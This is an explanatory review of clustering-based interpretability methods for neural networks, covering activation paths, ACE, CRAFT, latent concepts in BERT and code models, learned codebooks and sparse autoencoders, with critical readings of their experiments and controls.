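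They also clustered the activity of a recurrent network at each moment as it read the path of a pen, one point at a time. The digits 2, 3 and 7 all begin with a similar curve at the top right, and at first they shared a cluster. The sevens left it once the stroke had gone far enough down to rule out a 2 or a 3. The threes separated from the twos later, when the stroke no longer fitted a 2.

### A planted shortcut

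İrsoy and Alpaydın judged their paths mostly by eye, while Kroeger and Bindschaedler added numerical measures and an experiment with a known answer. They trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs after adding a coloured square to the photographs, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. The network was right on 96.5% of test images with the same colour scheme. When they randomised the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%, so it had learned to rely almost entirely on the square's colour.

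They then clustered 10,000 images at four layers, with two clusters at each of the first three layers and three at the last. Three paths contained nearly all the images:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in 4,576 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red in 4,567 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | many colours |

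Path purity measures how well paths match classes. The purity of one path is the share of its images that belong to its most common class, and the overall score is the average over paths, weighted by size. For the three paths in the table, the score is (4,526 + 4,531 + 431) / 9,997, or about 0.95. Kroeger and Bindschaedler report 0.96 for test images with the usual colours and 0.54 for those with random colours.

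These purity scores almost equal the network's accuracy because both depend on how often colour and animal match. The network predicts the class from the colour, and the paths group images by colour. Purity therefore adds little here. The count of colours on each path is much more informative, and anyone who looked at the images on the first two paths would notice the squares.

Randomising the squares, which requires no clustering, proved that the network relied on colour. Four gradient-based methods for finding influential pixels also identified the red and blue squares, as did a search for each image's nearest neighbours among the activation vectors. The experiment shows that paths can reveal a strong shortcut, but not that they would reveal a subtle one that other methods miss.

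The table also shows how easily a cluster can be mislabelled. In the first three layers, images with other colours share clusters with the red ones. Someone who saw only the 4,572 images on the second path might label these clusters "red", when "not blue" describes them better. The mixed images get their own cluster only at the last layer, where Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose three clusters after trying several numbers and repeatedly finding a third group. This is a sensible way to explore data, but it means they fitted the number of clusters to the pattern they then reported.

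### How much of a prediction does a path preserve?

Kroeger and Bindschaedler ran a harder test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They trained a network to sort the portraits into bald people and people with black, blond, brown or grey hair, and it reached 87% accuracy on test images. They clustered each of four layers into five clusters, which allows 5⁴ = 625 paths. The 10,000 training images they used followed only 131 of these paths, and the forty most common paths covered 93% of the images.

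The random forest that predicts the network's output from the path reached its 90% fidelity only with all four layers and 15 clusters at the last one:

| Layers in the path | Clusters at the final layer | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 5 | 71% |
| Three earlier layers only | none | 78% |
| All four | 5 | 81% |
| All four | 10 | 88% |
| All four | 15 | 90% |

The 78% is probably the most interesting figure, because it shows that the clusters in the earlier layers already contain much of the information about the prediction. Kroeger and Bindschaedler don't give the score for always guessing the network's most common answer, which would make the 78% easier to judge.

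The rise in fidelity from 81% to 90% doesn't show that the earlier clusters are meaningful, because finer clusters in the final layer would raise fidelity regardless. That layer consists of the five class scores, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score, so dividing the scores more finely brings the path closer to the answer itself. A fidelity of 90% also only guarantees that the forest's accuracy is within ten percentage points of the network's.

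Kroeger and Bindschaedler try several numbers of clusters and choose the smallest at which fidelity levels off without adding too many possible paths. Going from 5 to 15 final clusters triples the number of possible paths, from 625 to 1,875. Their rule is reasonable, but users must decide how many paths are too many, and the paper includes no user study.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler interpret the paths by looking at samples. One path contains men in business clothes with short, dark hair, and the network predicts brown hair for all of them. Five of these men are labeled "black hair", although they look much like the rest. The researchers plausibly conclude that the labels are ambiguous. This is a useful discovery about the data that someone reading the network's errors one by one might have missed.

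### Do small changes to an image change its path?

Path agreement is the share of layers at which an altered image falls in the same cluster as the original. If the path 2 → 5 → 1 → 3 becomes 2 → 5 → 4 → 3, three of the four layers match, so the agreement is 75%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler averaged this over 1,000 portraits.

With mild noise (a standard deviation of up to 0.1), agreement stayed at 97% or more. It was 90% at 0.25 and fell below 40% above 0.5. For comparison, the network's reported "accuracy" was 93% at 0.25 and dropped to 73% under the strongest noise. This can't be ordinary accuracy, because it starts at 100% for unaltered images, while the network was right on only about 86% of the validation portraits. It seems to measure how often the network's answer stays the same after noise is added.

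Rotation had a modest effect and shifting a larger one:

| Change to the portrait | Path agreement | "Accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation setting of 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Shifts of up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| Shifts of up to 5%, scaling by up to 10% | 78.0% | 92.0% |
| All three | 77.4% | 90.4% |

Kroeger and Bindschaedler say that agreement drops to 78% when images are rotated by 10° with the strongest scaling, but their results show 87.2% for that combination. Agreement came close to 78% only when they also shifted the images. Part of the drop may come from how they recorded the convolutional layer. They flattened its 8 × 8 grid of positions into one vector, so the same feature in a neighbouring position counts as a different neuron.

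They propose path agreement as an early warning that a network is becoming unreliable, since paths change before predictions do. But measuring it requires the unaltered version of each image, which a system in use doesn't have. Agreement also depends on the number of clusters. With one cluster per layer it is always 100%, and with many small clusters even a tiny change can move an image into a different cluster.

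### A larger network

Transformers have no linear regions to serve as exact clusters, but k-means can still group their activation vectors. Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied it to a Vision Transformer, a transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They recorded which cluster each of 150,000 images fell into at three of the network's blocks, with 20 clusters each, and at the output, with 100. An image's path is its sequence of four clusters. The images followed 28,712 of the 20³ × 100 = 800,000 possible paths, and the 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images.

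Kroeger and Bindschaedler report that the images used 28,712 paths, or 3.6% of the 800,000 possible, but 150,000 images could have used at most 19%. It is better to compare the result with chance. Assigning each image a path at random would have used about 137,000 paths, so the images are more concentrated than chance would produce. Still, the other 53% of the images are spread over more than 27,000 paths, with fewer than three images per path on average, which is too few for anyone to find a pattern. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also give no fidelity for this network, so it is unclear how much of its predictions the paths preserve.

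Kroeger and Bindschaedler named the clusters with gpt-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI. They showed it groups of images whose paths differed at a single layer and asked what set each group apart. Its labels included "cool blue hues" for an early block and "clear-sky backdrop" for a later one. Other labels, such as "forms", "shapes" and "light", would fit almost any photograph. They prompted the model for a distinguishing feature whether or not there was one, and didn't test whether the labels help anyone predict which cluster a new image will join.

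The method takes little compute. On a laptop, running the 150,000 images through the network took about an hour and a half, and clustering took less than two minutes.

### Rare paths as a sign of unfamiliar images

An image unlike anything in the training data might follow a path that few or no training images took. Kroeger and Bindschaedler built a detector on this idea, using different clusters from those described so far. It reduces each activation vector to six statistics (maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and length) and clusters these with a Gaussian mixture instead of k-means. If an image's statistics are too unlikely at some layer, the detector records −1 in place of the cluster number. It flags the image if the complete path is rare among the training images.

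They tested the detector on three networks, one trained on faces, one on house numbers and one on small photographs, with seven sets of unfamiliar images for each. It reached an average AUC of 0.97 on all three. The best competing method scored 0.94 for faces, 0.96 for house numbers and 0.79 for small photographs.

However, they chose the number of clusters using images from a collection that also supplies one of the seven test sets. This can't explain the whole result, because even if the detector had scored a perfect 1 on that set, its average on the other six would still be about 0.96. But the choice did give the detector some information about what unfamiliar images look like. They also chose the six statistics because these worked well in practice.

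Kroeger and Bindschaedler argue that the same abstraction makes paths both interpretable and good at detection. The detector's success doesn't support this, because nobody has shown that its clusters mean anything to people. Two images with completely different content can have the same mean, variance and length in a layer.

### ACE clusters pieces of images

A path gives the whole image one cluster per layer, even if the image shows a wheel, a face and some grass. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cluster parts of images instead. Their method, ACE, explains one class at a time:

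1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each into segments at three scales, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. Large segments tend to capture objects, and small ones textures.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activation vector at one late layer.
3. Run k-means with k = 25, and keep the 40 segments nearest to each centroid. Discard clusters that are small or come from only a few images.
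4. Score how each remaining cluster, or concept, affects the prediction.

The last step uses TCAV, a measure that needs a direction in the activation space to represent the concept. One way to find this direction is to train a linear classifier to separate the concept's segments from random images. The TCAV score is the percentage of images in the class for which a small step in this direction raises the network's output for the class. The size of the increase doesn't affect the score, so a concept that raises the output slightly on every image scores 100%. *FastCAV* (2025) describes a faster way to compute the direction, and ACE found similar patches with it.

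Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, another image classifier. For police vans, the lettering on the van mattered and the asphalt did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 basketball training images they checked, which explains how the network could have learned to rely on them.

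Thirty people also took part in two tests of ACE. In the first, they looked for the odd one out among six pictures, and they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with concepts that people had labelled by hand. In the second, they chose whether segments from one concept or random segments from the same class were more meaningful, and they picked the concept 95.6% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, 56% on average gave the most common answer or a synonym.

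These results show that the concepts are coherent, although ACE had already removed the segments that fitted worst. To test whether the network also uses them, Ghorbani and colleagues removed concepts from 1,000 new images. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. When shown only these five, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy.

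In another experiment, the researchers pasted pieces of a class's four main concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages. A patch of zebra skin, without a body or legs, was enough for the network to classify an image as "zebra". For such classes, the arrangement of the parts seems to have little effect on the classification.

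ACE can split what people see as one concept into several. For example, it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts. The grey filling is also unlike anything in ordinary photographs. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) warns that working with segments could bias the explanations.

### CRAFT lets a patch contain several concepts

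K-means has to put each segment in a single cluster. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, remove this restriction. They cut rectangular crops, which need no grey filling, from images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong. They collect the crops' activation vectors as the rows of a matrix A and look for two matrices U and W, with no negative entries, that make

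‖A − UWᵀ‖²

as small as possible. The columns of W are the concepts, and each row of U contains the amounts of each concept in one crop. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. K-means minimises the same quantity under the stricter condition that each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the vector for "grass" is (4, 0) and the vector for "wheel" is (0, 4). A crop with the activation vector (3, 2) is then 0.75 grass plus 0.5 wheel. With these two vectors as centroids, k-means would put the crop in the grass cluster, because its squared distance is 5 to grass and 13 to wheel, and the explanation would leave out the wheel.

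To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation vector and runs the rest of the network on it. It repeats this to measure the variance of the output. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variance that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are held fixed. If the output were 2m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers for two concepts, their indices would be 4/5 and 1/5. Unlike TCAV, the index reflects the size of an effect, including effects that arise only in combination with other concepts. But it ignores the effect's direction, so a concept that lowers the class score can also rank as important.

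Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol and TCAV rankings by removing concepts from the activations in order of importance. The output changed faster with the Sobol ranking. This ablation is direct evidence that the Sobol ranking is closer to what the network uses.

CRAFT can also split a vague concept by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising them again at an earlier layer, and it can mark where in an image a concept appears. For example, ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". CRAFT traced the error to two concepts, dirt and ski trousers. People clearing snow often wear such trousers, and the network had apparently detected them on the astronaut.

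The most demanding human test measured whether explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied a few images with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers on new images without an explanation. The scores below divide their accuracy by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. Heatmaps are images that highlight influential pixels.

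| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without locations | ACE | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Types of leaf | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped a great deal on huskies and wolves, where the task was to find a bias in the network. By the last session, its users predicted 95.5% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. On leaves, its lead over the best heatmap was too small to mean much with about 30 people per group. On foxes, where the task was to understand complicated errors, CRAFT's users ended at 49.4%, no better than chance, while people without explanations reached 58.8%. So concepts that people find clear can still fail to help them, or even mislead them.

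People also often failed to tell CRAFT's concepts apart. Participants had to pick, from five image crops, the one that showed a different concept from the same class. Machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and other people 61%. After CRAFT had split the concepts, experts succeeded 75% of the time and other people 67%, although the improvement for experts could be due to chance. ACE's 99% came from a test too different from this one to rank the two methods.

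### What paths and patches each leave out

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also ran CRAFT on their hair-colour network, so the two kinds of explanation can be compared on the same predictions. For blond hair, CRAFT's main concepts were hair highlights, warm colours and dark backgrounds. It ranked them by importance and could show where each appeared in a portrait.

The paths showed how the network grouped whole portraits. One path, 4 → 0 → 0 → 2, contained mostly women with darker blond hair against warm backgrounds. Another, 3 → 0 → 0 → 2, contained platinum blondes against black or white. The two paths differ only at the first of the four layers, so the network separates these portraits early and groups them together later. Several brown-haired people misclassified as blond were on the same path as the darker blondes, a connection that a list of patch concepts doesn't show. But the path doesn't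 show whether the warm colour was in the hair or the background, or how much it affected the prediction.

Both methods suggest that the network relies on background colour, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler take the agreement between the methods as support. But they didn't change the backgrounds to see whether the predictions changed, so this reliance is unconfirmed. There is particular reason to doubt a finding about colour, because Fel and colleagues found that CRAFT returns mainly colour-based concepts even from a network with random weights.

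Konforti and colleagues combine some of the strengths of both approaches by using visual words, which record a cluster for each position and also link the layers. They found that clusters in a fully connected network resembled classes more closely towards the output, while those in a convolutional network remained varied and local even in the top layers. If a convolutional network recognises a pineapple from leaves in one place and rough skin in another, a single cluster for the whole image hides this. But a large classifier may need thousands of visual words per layer, more than their hardware could handle, so they modelled one class at a time, together with the classes that the network confused it with.

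## What does clustering reveal in language models, and is one cluster per word enough?

A language model computes an activation vector for every word at every layer, and the vector depends on the surrounding sentence. Elman averaged each word's activity over all its contexts, so a word had only one place in the tree. Researchers now usually cluster each occurrence separately, so "trump" the verb and "Trump" the surname can fall into different groups, which they call latent concepts. But each occurrence still belongs to only one group, although a word has a meaning, a grammatical role and a position in its sentence.

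### A thousand clusters in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They ran 250,000 sentences from news articles through a 12-layer version of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and recorded a vector for each word at each layer. The sentences contain about five million words, too many to cluster, so the researchers dropped function words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. That left about 210,000 occurrences, which they grouped into 1,000 clusters per layer with Ward's method.

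Memory limits how many points Ward's method can cluster, because the method needs the distance between every two points. With 200,000 points, there are about 20 billion pairs, which take 160 GB at eight bytes per distance. Dalvi and colleagues put the total memory requirement at about 400 GB. Doubling the number of points quadruples the memory needed.

They found no reliable automatic way to choose the number of clusters. They tried the elbow method, which picks the point where adding clusters stops reducing the total distance by much, and the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. They settled on 1,000 clusters by trial, because this avoided both clusters of more than 1,000 occurrences and many clusters with fewer than five different words.

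Three annotators then judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, using the original sentences as context. They found 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Their agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still be meaningful if merged with their neighbour in the tree.

The standard for "meaningful" was generous, since a shared suffix would have been enough. The fine distinctions between clusters are more interesting. BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for money, and land animals from sea animals and flying ones. Only 297 of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, meaning that at least 90% of their words had the same tag, and 229 matched a pattern of capitalisation. A cluster could match both. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts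 of speech into nine broad categories, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%.

In BERT's lowest layers, many clusters contained words that shared a string of letters, partly because BERT splits rare words into pieces. Clusters based on parts of speech became common only in the middle and upper layers. Clusters of words that begin a sentence appeared mainly in the last layers, although BERT receives each word's position before the first layer.

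One cluster combined "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It even included "housekeeping" from a headline about the good housekeeping of welfare staff. The cluster shows that BERT gives these words similar vectors, which Dalvi and colleagues reasonably see as a sign of bias. It can't show that gender influenced a particular prediction, because they weren't studying one.

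They also tried assigning new words to the cluster with the nearest centroid. This worked poorly because the clusters had irregular shapes, so they trained a classifier to recognise the clusters instead. The problem matters for later work, which often represents a cluster by its average.

### LACOAT explains single predictions

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, turned these clusters into explanations of individual predictions. Their method, LACOAT, works in four steps:

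1. Cluster the activation vectors of words in the training data with Ward's method.
2. For a new text, find the words that most influenced the prediction. LACOAT uses integrated gradients, which add up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one.
3. Assign the vectors of these words to clusters with a trained classifier.
4. Ask ChatGPT to describe what the text and the cluster have in common, without telling it the prediction.

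BERT and the similar model RoBERTa add a marker to each text, and the final classifier takes the marker's vector as input. In the last layer of a sentiment classifier, this marker is usually the most influential "word". Its cluster is a group of whole reviews, so LACOAT shows the user five of them. For a negative review that BERT misclassified as positive, the five contained both praise and criticism, which suggests that the prediction was unreliable.

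The third step is less exact than a single cluster label makes it seem. In BERT's last layer, the classifier chose the correct cluster for 84% of held-out words in a part-of-speech task and 68% in the sentiment task. The correct cluster was among its top five choices for 99% and 94% of words, respectively. Neighbouring clusters are evidently hard to tell apart, and about a third of the sentiment explanations would come from a neighbouring cluster instead of the correct one.

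Four annotators evaluated LACOAT on 50 predictions. By majority vote, the cluster helped them understand 44 predictions and hindered them on none, while ChatGPT's description helped on only 17. Of the 22 wrong predictions, the cluster helped with 17 and the description with only one. The description usually failed because ChatGPT had found no relationship to describe. Annotators also rated LACOAT at least as useful as two other methods in 89% of cases, including ties. All these ratings measure plausibility, because the annotators could not check what the network had used to make its predictions.

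To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average of the chosen cluster from the marker's vector in RoBERTa's last layer. This changed 44% of sentiment predictions and 46% of toxicity predictions. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed about 0.1% of predictions in each task.

The contrast has another possible explanation. If the marker's vector belongs to the chosen cluster, subtracting the cluster's average removes most of the vector, whatever the cluster means. For example, subtracting the average (4, 2) from its member (4, 3) leaves only (0, 1). A classifier given so little of the vector may predict the same class for every text, which would change about half the predictions in a balanced two-class task. Subtracting a random vector is a weak control for this because it leaves the original vector largely recognisable. On a third task, judging whether one sentence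 follows from another, subtracting the cluster's average changed only 9% of predictions. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information for this task is spread over several concepts.

### Clusters in models of program code

In code, the same symbol can have different functions. A less-than sign may compare two numbers, enclose a type, or open a block of PHP. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used k-means to sort about 310,000 tokens (words and symbols) into 350 clusters. The elbow method didn't give a clear number of clusters here either. In CodeBERT, a version of BERT for code, 328 of the 350 clusters (94%) matched a syntactic category at the same 90% threshold. That is far more than the 30% for parts of speech in BERT, which makes sense because the grammar of code is strict and repetitive. But the clusters matched only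 half of the available categories.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the clusters survive edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of members that two clusters share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged about 71% (reported as one minus the similarity, 0.288). It was about 67% after renaming variables and as low as 53% after reordering statements. They call the clusters robust, but an overlap of 53% after a harmless edit seems like a real weakness.

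Three researchers then looked at explanations of how CodeBERT identifies programming languages. The most influential token alone explained 24.3% of the cases. The cluster helped in a further 37.0%, and neither explained the remaining cases, nearly 39%. The researchers also saw a language model's description of each cluster, so the results don't show how much the cluster helped on its own.

### A learned codebook

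Hierarchical clustering runs out of memory, and k-means favours round clusters. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, tried a third option, a learned codebook. Some researchers train a codebook into the language model itself, but this one is a separate model trained on a frozen network's activation vectors. It has three parts:

- An encoder turns each activation vector h into a new vector z of the same length.
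- A codebook of 400 vectors replaces z with the nearest codebook vector e.
- A decoder tries to reconstruct h from e. Its attempt is ĥ.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 · ‖z − e‖²

small. The first term rewards good reconstructions, and the second keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook. Each codebook vector follows a running average of the outputs assigned to it, much as k-means moves a centroid to the average of its cluster. The method is therefore close to k-means in a space that the encoder has reshaped.

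Yu and colleagues measured time and memory on movie reviews, using vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-3B:

| Method | Running time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens | 229 GB for 200,000 tokens |
| K-means | 7 minutes for 500,000 tokens | 17.5 GB for 500,000 tokens |
| Codebook | 9 minutes for 500,000 tokens | 2.5 GB for 500,000 tokens |

Hierarchical clustering failed on datasets larger than 200,000 tokens. The codebook's memory advantage over k-means is less fundamental, because it comes from processing the data in small batches, and a version of k-means does that too.

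To compare the quality of the concepts, they removed each concept's direction from the vector that determines the prediction. If h is that vector and v is the concept's average, the removal gives

h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v,

which has no component left along v. They then measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed. A larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful concept. BERT and RoBERTa had extra training on each task, while Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B only received a prompt.

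| Model | Task | Codebook | K-means | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | News topics | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| RoBERTa | Movie reviews | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| RoBERTa | Toxic comments | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| BERT | News topics | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 |
| BERT | Movie reviews | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| BERT | Toxic comments | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| Llama | News topics | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
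| Llama | Movie reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Llama | Toxic comments | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Qwen | News topics | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| Qwen | Movie reviews | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Qwen | Toxic comments | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.167 |

The codebook has the highest average, 0.339, compared with 0.333 for hierarchical clustering and 0.308 for k-means. About two thirds of its lead over k-means comes from one row, BERT on news topics.

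On RoBERTa the three methods are within 0.02 of each other, apparently because any of them can remove nearly everything the classifier needs. If a classifier was certain and then lost all information about the class, its confidence would fall to 1/2 with two classes and 1/4 with four. That is a drop of 0.5 on reviews and comments and 0.75 on news topics, and the RoBERTa figures are close to both. In the LACOAT study, 95% of the clusters in RoBERTa's last layer consisted almost entirely of positive or almost entirely of negative reviews, so the average of nearly any cluster would point towards a class, and this test can't distinguish a precise concept from a crude one.

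It can't settle the number of clusters either. On RoBERTa's news topics, codebooks of 200, 400 and 800 vectors scored 0.720, 0.729 and 0.712.

On Llama, the codebook has more than twice the effect of k-means in every task, but the effects are small. On news topics, removing the codebook's concept changed the model's confidence by less than three percentage points. Yu and colleagues didn't remove a random direction for comparison, so their results alone don't show how much of this change would come from removing any direction. The only randomness is in the codebook's starting values, and on Qwen's news topics a random start gave 0.226 instead of 0.195, a larger gap than any between the three methods in the same row.

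They also asked three language models to rank the concepts by how well they explained 50 predictions in each of the 12 settings. The codebook had the best average rank in eight settings, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. The language models received the text, the prediction and the concepts but not the network's activity, so their rankings too measured plausibility. The prompt template also includes a name for each method, which may have revealed which method produced which concept.

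### Better controls for removing a concept

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, ran the missing controls on a related codebook. Theirs also has 400 vectors, but its decoder predicts the activations of a higher layer from those of a lower one. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the class from a vector for the whole text. They then removed the concept assigned to the most influential word and measured how often the probe was still right. As controls, they removed a random direction and the directions of other concepts in the codebook. These are the probe's accuracies on movie reviews:

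| Model | Nothing removed | Random direction | Another concept | Assigned concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% |
| BERT | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen | 87.3% | 87.5% | 70.6% | 61.1% |

Removing a random direction usually had almost no effect. On Llama, for example, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 90.4%. Removing an unrelated concept did much more damage. On Qwen it caused nearly two thirds of the drop that removing the assigned concept caused, and on Qwen's news topics it caused a larger drop. Removing the assigned concept had the larger effect in the other eight of the nine settings, so the concepts do contain something specific to the text, but comparing them only with random directions would greatly exaggerate how much. Removing an unrelated concept probably lowers accuracy because activation vectors in the upper layers tend to point in similar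 directions, so any cluster's average includes a part that all texts share.

The probe's 5.9% accuracy for RoBERTa is odd, because a probe with no information about the class would be right about half the time on a task with two classes. Being wrong 94% of the time means that the removal reversed the information about the class instead of erasing it. The probe is also a separate classifier, so the language model doesn't necessarily fail where the probe does.

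Garg and colleagues also had 14 annotators guess whether the model had called a review positive or negative, seeing only a word cloud of the concept. They were right 78% of the time with the codebook and 54% with hierarchical clustering, which is barely better than chance. This is a good test because the annotators had to predict the model's output, and the model had misclassified about half of the reviews. But there were only 19 reviews, so the difference amounts to about five reviews.

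### Several features in one vector

Every method so far puts a word in one cluster, which is awkward because a cluster can combine several properties. Under Dalvi and colleagues' labelling scheme, a cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of sentences would get four labels, for the country, the sport, the type of name and the position in the sentence. Sharma and colleagues likewise found clusters that mixed control flow, error handling and the use of names without matching any one category.

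If a word has ten independent yes-or-no properties, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a method with one cluster per word needs a cluster for each. Ten directions would be enough if the vector could be a sum of several of them. Clusters also hide what different combinations share. Suppose the vectors for four words are

dog = (4, 0, 0), dogs = (4, 0, 3), car = (0, 4, 0), cars = (0, 4, 3).

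K-means with four clusters represents "dog", "dogs", "car" and "cars" perfectly, but the clusters don't show that "dogs" and "cars" have something in common. The three directions "animal", "vehicle" and "plural" also represent the four words perfectly, and they make "plural" a separate feature.

The superposition hypothesis goes further. It proposes that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

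a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the network multiplies the vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If only a is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the negative ones. If a and b are both present, their readings are about 0.5 each and c's is −1, so the readings still identify the two features. If all three are present, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once.

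If the hypothesis is right, single neurons are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many features. The objection to clustering doesn't depend on this hypothesis. If a word has two independent properties, one cluster per word is too few, even when each property has its own neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate model that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A typical SAE calculates

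z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c,

where x is the activation vector, d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary's directions, and zᵢ is the strength of feature i. Training makes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ) small. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. A top-K SAE has no penalty and simply keeps the K largest strengths. Garg and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features for BERT's 768 neurons. The language model stays frozen, as it does with clustering.

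*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) treats k-means, CRAFT's factorisation and SAEs as versions of one problem, dictionary learning, with different constraints. K-means represents each vector with only one direction, at a strength of 1, while a top-K SAE can use up to K directions at any strength.

K-means and SAEs are even closer than this suggests. The squared distance from x to a centroid d is ‖x‖² − 2x · d + ‖d‖², and ‖x‖² is the same for every centroid. The nearest centroid is therefore the one with the largest value of

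x · d − ‖d‖²/2,

which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, like the input to the ReLU in an SAE. K-means acts as an SAE that keeps only its strongest feature and sets that feature's strength to 1. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) accordingly treats the autoencoder as the general method, with k-means as a special case.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* ranks the older methods by how many directions they use for each vector. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and uses nearly all of them for each vector. The non-negative factorisation in CRAFT uses fewer directions than principal component analysis but more than k-means. It reconstructs the vectors less accurately than principal component analysis, but its concepts are easier to interpret. Using more directions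 makes a reconstruction more accurate but gives the reader more to interpret for each word.

SAEs have their own problems. They can split one concept across several features, and two SAEs trained on the same data from different random initial weights can learn different features. A separate question is whether their features reflect the trained network more than the text it reads.

### Do several features explain more than one cluster?

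Yu and colleagues also compared their codebook with SAEs that other researchers had already trained for two newer models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. They used the SAEs in two ways. In the first, they assigned each word to its strongest SAE feature, averaged the activation vectors of all words with the same feature, and removed that average's direction. In the second, they set the strongest feature, or the five strongest, to zero and let the SAE rebuild the vector. The table shows the change in confidence:

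| Model and task | Codebook | Average for the top feature | Top feature set to zero | Top five set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news topics | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Qwen, movie reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, news topics | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
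| Gemma, movie reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The paper's main comparison uses only the first two columns for Qwen, where the codebook always does best. When all the variants are included, the codebook does best in three of six settings. Zeroing five features does better on Qwen's toxic comments and Gemma's news topics. A version that averages over words with the same five top features does better on Gemma's movie reviews, with a score of 0.031.

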